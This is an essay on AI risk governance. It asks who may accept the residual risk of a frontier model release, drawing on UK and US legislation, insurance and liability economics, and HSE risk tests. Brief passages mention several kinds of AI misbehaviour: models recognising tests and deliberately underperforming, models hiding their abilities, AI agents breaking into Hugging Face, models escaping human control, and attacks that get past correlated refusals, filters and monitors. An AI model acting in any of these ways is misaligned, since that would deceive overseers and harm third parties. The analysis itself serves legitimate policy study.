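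The AI Security Institute tests many models before release, but only because developers let it. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will get access to a model, or that anyone will act if the institute and the company disagree about its safety. The institute had too little time to finish testing Astra, for example. In risk acceptance terms, the institute is an adviser, and the committee wants the state to have an overseer as well.

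Deciding what risk is acceptable is also different from approving each model. Under the committee's principle, ministers could set a limit, a developer's executive could sign that a model is within it, and officials could stop the release if they doubted the executive's claim, much as in American aviation. The principle would also allow a system that requires a licence for every model.

The committee also names five approaches that "may be necessary" together, including "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm". The duty is unqualified in that summary form, whereas the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 limits the employer's duties with the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable".

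Taken literally, an unqualified duty would make a developer break the law whenever its model contributed to an injury, however careful it had been, so there would be no lawful residual risk to sign off. The committee can hardly intend this, because it also wants the government to define which risks are acceptable. Some limit on the duty therefore seems likely, and its wording would determine who has to prove what. If Parliament copied the 1974 Act, a developer would have to show that any precaution it left out was not reasonably practicable. If Parliament required only reasonable care, as SB 1047 did, the person suing or prosecuting would probably have to show that the developer had been careless.

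The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to identify the risks. The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also holds that responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which for most dangers built into a model would be the developer.

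On 4 June 2026, a speaker in the House of Lords proposed something closer to the bankers' regime, calling for "AI responsible officers across business" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The title alone does not establish whether such an officer could refuse a release or would only take the blame for one.

### The government's position and the case against approval

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding rules on the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that it had not introduced a bill to do so as of October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used the power. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the government instead announced a team to respond to incidents involving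 AI agents.

Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, on 23 September that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration. That range appears to exclude a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban proposed by Alex Sobel, chair of the human rights committee. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government replied that this was not the right approach.

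Burnham went further on 30 November, in evidence to MPs that Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces. The AI Security Institute had just written to Burnham that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though it remained highly uncertain. Burnham put forward four principles for international talks:

1. People must be able to control AI at every level and intervene when it goes wrong.
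2. Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the companies.
4. Governments should maximise the benefits of AI while closing down the risks.

Experts based inside a company would see much more than readers of a published report. But Burnham mentioned only checking, not a power to stop a release. Burnham also told MPs that some people at the leading developers, including Anthropic, had said governments needed to intervene. That weakens the objection that regulation would be imposed on an unwilling industry, although a company may welcome rules that its competitors would find harder to meet.

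The main argument against statutory approval is that nobody yet knows what to require. *Trust but Verify* calls this an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, and governments that wait may leave people unprotected. Laws such as SB 53 are supposed to produce the missing evidence first. The lack of evidence is a good reason not to write detailed safeguards into a statute, but a weaker reason to leave the final decision with the developer. An official with the power to stop a release could use whatever evidence was available at the time, as the chief executive does.

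Approval also needs skilled staff, and many people with the skills work for the companies. The business committee concedes that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can recruit them. It also acknowledges that American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could still, like the EU, set conditions on services that companies sell to its residents. It could do much less about a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

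Ministers have argued that existing regulators already cover AI where people use it, and Westminster Brief records one saying so in the Commons in May 2026. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, replied that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and raised the case for compulsory vetting before release. Vetting would have helped only if the examiners had looked for that kind of harm and could have required a fix. The minister's answer also has a gap, because a regulator that acts at the point of use usually deals with a model after the developer has accepted the risk and released it.

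| Law or proposal | Who accepts the remaining risk | By what standard | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The developer | Its own tiers, plus a safety margin | Outside evaluators, AI Office | The Commission, usually after release |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Its own published framework | State officials, from reports | Nobody outside the company |
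| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | Its own published framework | New state office | Nobody outside the company |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer; a senior officer certifies compliance | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yearly outside auditor | A court, at the attorney general's request |
| White House commitment (voluntary) | The developer | Its own internal standards | Auditor it hires, board committee | Nobody outside the company |
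| Commons committee (proposal) | Government decides which risks are acceptable | Thresholds not yet defined | Independent verifiers | Public authorities, under new powers |

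## Whether anyone can accept a risk on behalf of third parties

Under the AI laws now in force in the European Union and California, a developer decides for itself whether to accept the risk that remains after its precautions. Much of that risk falls on people who have no dealings with the company. A station commander who accepts a risk to aircrews at least serves in the same force as they do, but an executive who releases a model has no such tie to a hospital that a gang uses the model to attack.

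The case against company sign-off fits into three lines:

1. Nobody may impose a serious risk on other people without their consent, a public mandate or adequate compensation.
2. An executive who signs off a frontier AI model has none of these.
3. So the executive's signature cannot justify the risk.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who defends company sign-off has to reject at least one of them. The argument is about whether the law should leave this decision to the company, so showing that the release was legal does not answer it.

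### Consent

Conventional risk analysis multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity, adds up the results, and accepts the risk if the total benefits are greater. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this ignores who gets the benefits and who bears the harm. In one of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairer, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Venting would kill ten people on average, so the calculation favours sending the repairer. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairer because it would be unfair to that person.

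Averages are also a poor guide to rare catastrophes. A seat-belt law that lowers expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300 will save about 100 people each year, because random variation mostly cancels out over a great many journeys. Nuclear wars are too rare for this to happen, and the worst dangers of frontier AI are more like nuclear war than road traffic.

Hansson starts instead from a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, and asks when that right may be overridden. Actual consent cannot be a general requirement, because anyone in Stockholm could then stop everyone else from driving there, and could stop the neighbours from heating their houses with coal. Almost all industry would have to close. The same rule would let a single objector anywhere in the world block every AI model, including models that nearly everyone else wanted.

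Asking what people would agree to under fair conditions does not help much either. Some people judge a gamble by its worst outcome and others by its average, and Hansson finds that nobody has shown they would settle on the same rule. Another compromise would let the right not to be put at risk lapse when the probability of harm is small enough. But as the philosopher Robert Nozick observed, a tradition in which stealing a penny violates someone's rights has no principled way to choose the cut-off. Hansson reports that proposed cut-offs for risks of death are usually 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and treats these figures as evidence of what people accept, which may differ from what they ought to accept.

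Hansson's own answer relies on people exchanging risks and benefits. I may drive and endanger you if you may drive and endanger me, and we both gain from having cars. The exchange can also be less direct, as when you live near a factory whose product only I use and I live near one whose product only you use. But mutual benefit alone would allow a society to give all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that was barely better off than it would be on its own. Hansson therefore holds that a person may be put at risk only if the whole arrangement of risks and benefits is fair and leaves that person better off.

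This is more plausible than requiring consent, and it means the first premise is incomplete, because a fair share of the benefits can also help to justify a risk that someone never agreed to.

### What third parties gain

Frontier AI could benefit many people who never use it. A hospital that buys no AI may still run software that defenders repaired with a model like Astra, and a patient may take a medicine that researchers found sooner with a model's help. An argument that counts only the risks of release would be one-sided, because holding a model back also leaves people exposed to attacks and diseases it could have prevented, and they did not consent to that either.

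Suppose that medicines discovered with a model lower each patient's yearly chance of death by 1 in 50,000, while misuse of the model raises everyone's by 1 in 100,000. If everyone can get the medicines, everyone is safer on balance, and someone who was never asked has little ground for complaint. If only three-quarters of the population can get them, total deaths still fall, but the other quarter bears the added risk without the benefit. The release would be acceptable under conventional risk analysis in both cases. Under Hansson's rule, it would be acceptable in the second case only if the people without the medicines gained in some other way.

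An executive can do something for people who bear the risk of a release without sharing its benefits, for instance by giving hospitals' defenders early access. But the company earns money from the release even if some people get only the risk, and a promise of future cures is easy to make and hard to check. Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, which concerns the total benefits and risks more than how they are distributed.

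### A public mandate

Safety law often lets a company expose people to risk without their consent. A chemical firm does not need its neighbours' permission for the risk that remains once it has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. But it owes them a duty to take those precautions, and can breach it without hurting anyone. The trustees of the Science Museum were convicted of breaching the same duty without proof that anyone had been harmed. Parliament imposed the duty, HSE sets the limits of tolerable risk, and inspectors can stop the work, so a plant manager who signs off the remaining risk does so within constraints set by public bodies.

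*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for aircraft software. Manufacturers must document the software throughout its life to a set standard, and American and European authorities can audit the records. Manufacturers still make many of the decisions but do not choose the standard.

California's elected politicians have made a public decision to let AI companies operate, and a defender of the companies could say this gives them a mandate too. The politicians considered two approaches. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned unreasonably risky releases, and signed SB 53, which lets developers write their own thresholds. It is much less clear that they decided how much danger the companies may impose, since SB 53 sets no limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Nobody in public office has said whether a probability of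 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million would be acceptable.

Who has the authority to accept this risk matters because some estimates of the danger are very high. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event. These are opinions about AI as a whole, not measurements of the risk from one model. But even if 500 releases shared that 5% equally, each would carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such an event. A public body could decide that the benefits justify the risk or that the estimate is wrong, but an executive who decides this alone is relying on authority that voters never gave to anyone.

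A mandate from voters in one place does not cover people elsewhere. California's legislature answers to Californians, but a model released there can help someone attack a hospital in Kenya. A vote also does not make every imposed risk fair, because a majority can give itself the benefits and leave the danger to a minority, as in Hansson's divided society. A limit on each individual's risk, like HSE's, gives the minority some protection.

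### Compensation and the judgment-proof problem

If a company pays in full for the harm it causes, the people harmed lose little and the company has a reason to cause less. A company can agree on such payments with its customers in advance, but third parties have to sue after the harm is done. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the draft report of that name, points out that contracts cannot protect third parties in this way because they have none with the developer.

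Suing helps only if the defendant can pay. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything a court awards against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects precautions. A person with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. For the same reason, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on making it safe.

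Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The developer would bear at most a tenth of the loss.

- The total expected loss is $1 trillion × 0.001 = $1 billion a year.
- The developer's expected liability is $100 billion × 0.001 = $100 million a year.
- A safeguard that halves the probability prevents $500 million of expected loss a year, but saves the developer only $50 million.

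If the safeguard costs $300 million a year, it is well worth buying for society, but a developer that considered only its own liability would leave it out. The British test would require the safeguard because its cost is less than its benefit, which is far from grossly disproportionate.

The result also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care, which gives it a stronger reason to meet the required standard. Suppose the safeguard costs $80 million a year. Under strict liability, the safeguard still reduces expected liability by only $50 million, so the developer does not buy it. If the courts treat the safeguard as the required standard of care, buying it removes the whole $100 million of expected liability, so the developer buys it. But negligence creates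 this incentive only if a court can tell what the proper standard was and whether the developer met it.

Shavell's model describes a company that responds only to money. Real executives also have consciences and reputations, and the threat of prison can deter people whose assets are too small for a fine to matter. As an exception to the theory, a company close to bankruptcy may sometimes spend too much on safety, because victims can no longer claim money it has already spent. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this cannot happen with precautions that only limit the size of a disaster, such as a faster way to shut a model down.

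Whether the leading developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025) considered a $20 billion liability in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, but most smaller developers probably could not. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay would depend largely on whether investors put in more money after the disaster.

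Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. By August 2026, it had raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, and some backers expected it to list on the stock market at $2 trillion or more (Gerut, 2026). Even a company valued at $2 trillion might not be able to cover the trillion-dollar disaster in the example, because a valuation reflects expected earnings, and investors would expect far less from a company whose model had just caused a catastrophe. Trout also notes that the assets of such companies are largely algorithms, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and the skills of their staff, who can leave for a competitor.

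Even a company with unlimited money could not compensate the dead. For the most serious harms, compensation can only support the survivors and give the developer a reason to be careful beforehand.

### Insurance and liability proposals

Insurance would cover only a small part of a catastrophic loss. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, estimates that any one business can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. Together with the full value of the $100 billion developer, that would cover 12% of a trillion-dollar loss. The loss would also use up nearly all of the roughly $1.1 trillion in spare capital that American property and casualty insurers hold. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the disasters people fear most from AI. Insurers are now withdrawing from smaller AI risks as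 well. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. Its main argument is that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence. Strict liability would make cases easier to win, but it would not give the developer more money to pay damages. By Shavell's reasoning, it could even give the developer less reason to take care than a perfectly enforced negligence rule would. Since courts would struggle to enforce such a rule against a secretive developer, the bill may still be an improvement.

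Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would require liability insurance instead of relying on auditors chosen by the developers, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own capital. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve companies' precautions when insurers can observe how careful they are, and to weaken those precautions when insurers can't. To judge this, an AI insurer would probably need the kind of access to internal systems that Anthropic gave METR. It would also care mostly about its own share of the loss, so an insurer liable for $20 billion of a trillion-dollar disaster would have only a fiftieth of society's financial incentive to prevent it.

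Other proposals would make more money available to cover damage. An article in Lawfare suggests making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for. Five developers worth $100 billion each could then cover half of a trillion-dollar loss, provided the disaster did not reduce their own value. Each would have a reason to watch the others, although careful companies would object to paying for a reckless one. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest in normal years and lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

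*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover the loss and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. This goes furthest towards solving Shavell's problem, because the developer pays before any disaster bankrupts it. In the example, a full fee would be $1 billion a year. The $300 million safeguard would halve the risk and save the developer $500 million in fees, so the developer would buy it. But the fee is only as accurate as the risk estimate it is based on. Trout would get this estimate by surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. If the experts put the risk ten times too low, the safeguard would save only $50 million in fees, and the developer would again leave it out.

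A legislature can accept a risk on the public's behalf without guaranteeing full compensation, as Congress did for nuclear power. According to Kierans and colleagues, the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident at the most insurance available to the industry, although the damage could be far greater. Victims could therefore go partly unpaid, but Congress made that choice openly, for plants that federal inspectors supervise. A frontier developer that cannot pay for a catastrophe leaves the public with the same kind of shortfall, but no legislature has agreed to it.

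The second premise is therefore fairly sound for the worst harms. For smaller ones, such as a data breach costing a few million dollars, a large developer can pay in full, so the argument against letting it sign off the risk is much weaker.

### Several signatories facing one public

Several companies build frontier models, and each decides separately what to release, but the public bears the risk from all of them. Suppose five developers could each publish the weights of a similar, dangerous model. All five mean well, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers it would be 65%.

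When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even if the group is right on average. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. If N people each independently err with probability p, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

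Because of the unilateralist's curse, a signatory should set a higher bar when others could also go ahead than when deciding alone. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should go ahead on any positive estimate of a project's value, but if four people could each go ahead, each should do so only if their estimate exceeds zero by at least the typical error in such estimates. An executive who thinks a release is probably only just worthwhile should therefore hold back if several competitors have considered the same question and declined.

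Developers' errors are unlikely to be independent. Developers use similar tests and hire from the same small group of researchers, so they may all miss the same flaw. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a defect in a shared test causes all five developers to err, and that otherwise each errs independently, often enough to make its overall error rate 10%.

| Errors among five developers | At least one errs | A majority errs | All five err |
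|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Partly shared | 28% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors make it less likely that anyone releases the dangerous model and far more likely that everyone does. If five developers independently judge a model safe, their agreement is strong evidence, but if they all relied on the same test, it is little better than one opinion. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), treats a general bias towards optimism as a separate problem from the curse. In the example, such a bias would raise every developer's error rate above 10%. Commercial pressure could well have that effect.

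A majority vote among the developers would cut the chance of a wrong release to below 1% if their errors were independent, but would not reduce it if they all made the same errors. Bostrom and colleagues also ask who should have a vote. Limiting it to those able to act leaves out the millions of people affected, and any company that stopped building such models because it thought them too dangerous. They suggest deferring to laws and other institutions where these prevent people from acting alone. But national laws leave the same problem between countries, since the most permissive country may decide for the rest. Voluntary agreement has worked at least once. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

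Too many vetoes can block beneficial models. If a release needed approval from five bodies, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, at least one would refuse a beneficial model 41% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent would be the extreme case, with billions of vetoes.

Critics of the idea of a unilateralist's curse think the world owes a great deal to people who acted alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues this. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done some good in periods when scholars deferred too much to authority. It is not obvious that companies competing to sell AI models are too deferential.

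### When a competitor has already released

Some developers' rules link their decisions to those of their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to how much risk their models added to that from competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Such a clause can let a developer relax its safeguards once a competitor has released a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

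OpenAI's policy sets the clearest conditions for relaxing safeguards in response to a competitor. The company must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that relaxing its own safeguards will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to support that claim. Anthropic had a similar clause but has since rewritten its policy, which now requires its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any risk report that relies heavily on this argument.

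The reasoning behind these clauses is somewhat persuasive. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from one model, blocking the same request on another may protect nobody. Safeguards also cost money and turn away legitimate users, who may move to a less careful company. A responsible developer could therefore lose customers and influence without making the public any safer.

A developer can seldom be sure that a competitor's less safe model has made its own safeguards pointless. Williams and colleagues point out that it would have to measure the competitor's model and safeguards from outside, when developers struggle to assess their own. Criminals may not know about the competitor's model, or may find it harder to use. They may also do more damage with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. Accidents are a separate problem, because more people receive harmful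 medical advice when more people use unsafe models. And if each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

Small increases in risk also compound. If each release raises the total risk by 5%, which a developer might reasonably call small, 20 releases raise it to about 2.7 times its original level. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also compare developers to the owners of a series of asbestos mines that each exposed the same worker. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

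These clauses could make the unilateralist's curse worse. In the five-developer example, there is a 41% chance that at least one developer wrongly publishes its model, and the others could then cite that mistake to justify relaxing their own safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the competitor would slow the decline in safeguards but might not stop it, because a developer can stay slightly safer than the least careful company while that company keeps getting worse.

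## Whether the legal test works when the risk cannot be measured

A developer that relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model needs to know roughly how much risk each model adds. The British test of gross disproportion also requires an estimate of risk, because it weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk the precaution would remove. The coal mine cases concerned falling rock, which mining engineers had seen many times, whereas the estimate of risk for a frontier model is often a guess.

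### One safeguard and two estimates

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer fears criminals will use its new model in an attack that kills 10,000 people. It could add a safeguard for £100 million. At £2 million for each death prevented, the attack would do £20 billion of harm. The disproportion factor is 10, so the developer must pay for any safeguard that costs up to ten times its benefit.

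If the safeguard lowers the chance of the attack by 1 in 100, say from 3% to 2%, its benefit is £20 billion ÷ 100 = £200 million. This is twice the cost, so the developer must add the safeguard. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in 10,000, the benefit is £2 million. Even ten times that is less than the £100 million cost, so the developer may leave the safeguard out.

| Reduction in the chance of the attack | Benefit | Most the developer must spend | Is the £100 million safeguard required? |
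|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £200 million | £2 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | £20 million | £200 million | Yes |
| 1 in 2,000 | £10 million | £100 million | Borderline |
| 1 in 10,000 | £2 million | £20 million | No |

Without the factor of 10, the borderline would be 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 2,000. The factor therefore protects the public against a tenfold error in the estimate, but not against a larger one.

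Estimates matter just as much in ordinary industry. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people and injure 340. If analysts put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year and the plant will run for 25 years, preventing the explosion is worth £9,283. HSE considers it unlikely that the company would have to spend more than 10 times that amount, even for an accident this serious, so it might have to spend about £93,000. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, it might have to spend £9.3 million. But the analysts can draw on a long record of accidents at other plants.

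### How far apart the estimates lie

Published estimates of AI risk mostly concern the technology as a whole. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extinction-level event. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer say that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone creates superintelligence, which suggests a probability of around 50% or more. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of this danger.

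The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Collman and colleagues assume that someone succeeds in building superintelligence. But if the risk were spread equally over 500 releases, a total of 5% would mean 1 in 10,000 per release, and a total of 50% would mean 1 in 1,000. Even if the event killed only 10,000 people, the legal test would require a £100 million safeguard that removed the whole risk of a release if that risk were 1 in 1,000, but not if it were 1 in 10,000.

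NASA's engineers and managers disagreed even more about the space shuttle, but its flight record eventually settled the disagreement. There is no such record for the worst AI harms. Ziosi and colleagues note that modellers may have to rely on experts' estimates instead, and that researchers have done little to establish how well this works for frontier AI. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* warns that when nobody can test the competing theories, confidence depends on how the experts were chosen and how their bias was managed. This is a problem for AI because many of the experts work for the developers.

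Unlike a loose rock in a roof, attackers also adapt to the safeguards they face. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. A failure rate measured before release applies only to the people who tested the model and the attacks they knew. Testers may also give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than a determined criminal would.

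A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Collman and colleagues argue that a test shows only a lower limit on what a model can do, because a capable model could deliberately perform badly. Tests would then be least informative after a sudden jump in ability, which is when developers most need them.

Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 1 attack in 100. If their failures are independent, only 1 attack in a million gets past all three. But if 1 attack in 1,000 uses a trick that defeats all three, about 1 in 1,000 gets through, even though each safeguard still misses only 1 in 100 when tested alone. HSE expects nuclear plants to have diverse and segregated barriers, so that a single fault is unlikely to defeat them all. If a developer trains its model's refusals, its filters and its monitor on similar data, all three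 may miss much the same attacks.

### Modelling an attack step by step

Some researchers are trying to replace guesses about a whole catastrophe with estimates of its parts. In a method described by Ziosi and colleagues, Murray and colleagues choose representative scenarios and break each into a series of events. They estimate how likely each event would be without AI, use test scores and other indicators to judge how much AI changes that likelihood, and combine the results statistically.

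Suppose criminals launch 1,000 ransomware attacks on small firms each year. An attack succeeds if an employee opens a fake email (20%), the malicious software spreads (25%) and the firm has no usable backup (40%). The chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 2%, so 20 attacks succeed. If each successful attack costs £1 million, the yearly loss is £20 million. With AI, the criminals launch 2,000 attacks, and better emails and software raise the first two chances to 30% each. The chance of all three is now 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 3.6%, so 72 attacks succeed and the loss is £72 million. On these invented figures, AI adds £52 million to the yearly loss.

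A signatory could use this model to compare safeguards, such as whether blocking fake emails would do more good than blocking malicious code. The model also makes each assumption easy to challenge. But someone has to judge what a test score implies about whether employees would open emails in practice, and errors in the estimates multiply. If the estimates for the number of attacks and all three probabilities were each half the true value, the estimated loss would be a sixteenth of the true loss.

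Rodriguez and colleagues look for the steps that take an attacker the most resources and estimate how much AI reduces the resources needed. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt methods from the aerospace and nuclear industries. They work forwards from a model's abilities and backwards from possible harms, and allow for harm that builds up or spreads through society.

Murray's method has so far mainly produced nine models of cyber risk. Ziosi and colleagues call the field nascent, even though Wisakanto is one of their co-authors. Cyber risk is also relatively easy to model, because attacks happen often enough to provide a starting estimate. Nobody has comparable data on a loss of control over AI.

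HSE's experience suggests a modest use for such models. HSE values quantitative risk assessment because it reveals a system's weak points, but warns that the final number can mislead when used alone.

### Good practice set by the firms being judged

British employers usually don't have to make these calculations if they follow good practice. HSE looks for good practice first in legislation, approved codes of practice and government guidance. It also considers documents from standards bodies and guidance agreed by an industry's representatives, depending partly on how widely safety specialists accept them. An employer cannot use a cost-benefit calculation to avoid relevant good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective.

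AI has little of the more authoritative kinds of good practice. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. In those industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, and companies have to show they meet the definition. AI companies mostly governed themselves at the time. The comparison predates the EU's code of practice, but the code still lets each developer set its own tiers of risk.

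If the habits of five developers counted as good practice, each could meet the standard by copying the others and would have little reason to improve it. British law partly guards against this. HSE does not accept a practice merely because a whole industry follows it, and under Baker v Quantum a company that understands a danger better than average may be liable sooner than others. A frontier developer usually knows more about its model than any regulator does, so an English court might expect more of it than a published code requires.

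HSE can also borrow good practice from comparable hazards. Security researchers routinely keep hostile software off the internet while they test it. That practice is enough to show that OpenAI should have isolated the agents that broke into Hugging Face, without anyone estimating a probability. Other AI risks, such as a model that hides its abilities, have no such precedent, so the developer would still have to estimate the risk.

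### Precaution

HSE applies the precautionary principle when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely, and when the evidence is too uncertain for a normal risk assessment. That reason can be experience with similar hazards or a plausible theory of how the harm would happen. AI-assisted hacking qualifies because of experience, while the case for including a loss of control over AI would have to rest mainly on theory.

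Once the principle applies, HSE builds credible scenarios and makes cautious assumptions about them. For example, if a chemical might cause cancer, HSE can assume that it does and require strict controls. With genetically modified organisms, it gives more weight to how bad the consequences could be than to how likely they are. An AI regulator could similarly assume that criminals will get past a model's filters and ask what they could then do with it. Anthropic's old policy also made cautious assumptions about models that might have crossed a threshold.

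This approach carries over to AI fairly well, but the result depends on who chooses the scenario. HSE allows anything from a "most likely" worst case to the worst possible one, depending on the uncertainty. A developer choosing its own scenario could pick a mild one, while a regulator that always chose the worst would overestimate the risk. HSE accepts that standards based on unrealistic worst cases can impose costs disproportionate to their benefits.

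Precaution can also increase risk. HSE gives the example of a ban on one solvent that leads factories to use a more dangerous one. A developer could similarly argue that withholding its model would send customers to a less careful competitor. HSE compares the two risks in such cases, which again requires estimates.

### Making uncertainty count against the developer

Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act puts the burden of proof on the defendant, so a developer that has no idea how much a safeguard would help would struggle to justify leaving it out.

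HSE's checklist applies similar logic to the calculation itself, where some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If a precaution's cost exceeds the allowed multiple of its benefit by less than this factor, that is not a compelling reason to leave it out, unless the employer has already used the extreme value. In the AI example, the safeguard that lowers the chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000 costs 50 times its benefit, which is five times the allowed limit. A developer may leave the safeguard out if it knows the risk to within a factor of three, but not if its estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100.

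This gives the developer a good reason to study the risk. But if the uncertainty is a factor of 100, the developer would have to spend up to £2 billion on a safeguard with an estimated benefit of £2 million. The test would then require almost any safeguard that might work, and the developer could hardly ever show that it had done enough.

The burden of proof also falls on a company only after the prosecution has shown that the risk was real and not fanciful. A developer could hardly call the risk of AI hacking fanciful after the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might have more success making that argument about extinction, because experts dispute the theory.

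A criminal court usually rules after the harm has happened, which would be too late for a catastrophe. British inspectors can act earlier by serving a notice that requires improvements or stops the work. HSE's *Drafting notices* advises them that when improvement is needed but the missing precaution is hard to identify, the existence of a risk should be enough to uphold the notice. This approach would suit AI well, because an inspector would not need to know more than the developer about how to fix a model. The European Commission already has a comparable power over AI models.

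### If the harm has no limit

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, raise a problem with weighing the risk of extinction. If a release had even a negligible chance of causing it, the harm would seem infinitely severe. Any reduction in that chance would then be infinitely valuable, so no cost could be grossly disproportionate, and the developer would have to keep adding safeguards forever.

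They reply that the ALARP principle eases the problem, because the person responsible may go ahead once further risk reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But ALARP is not enough by itself, because it compares the cost of a reduction with its value. If that value is infinite, the developer can never stop reducing the risk.

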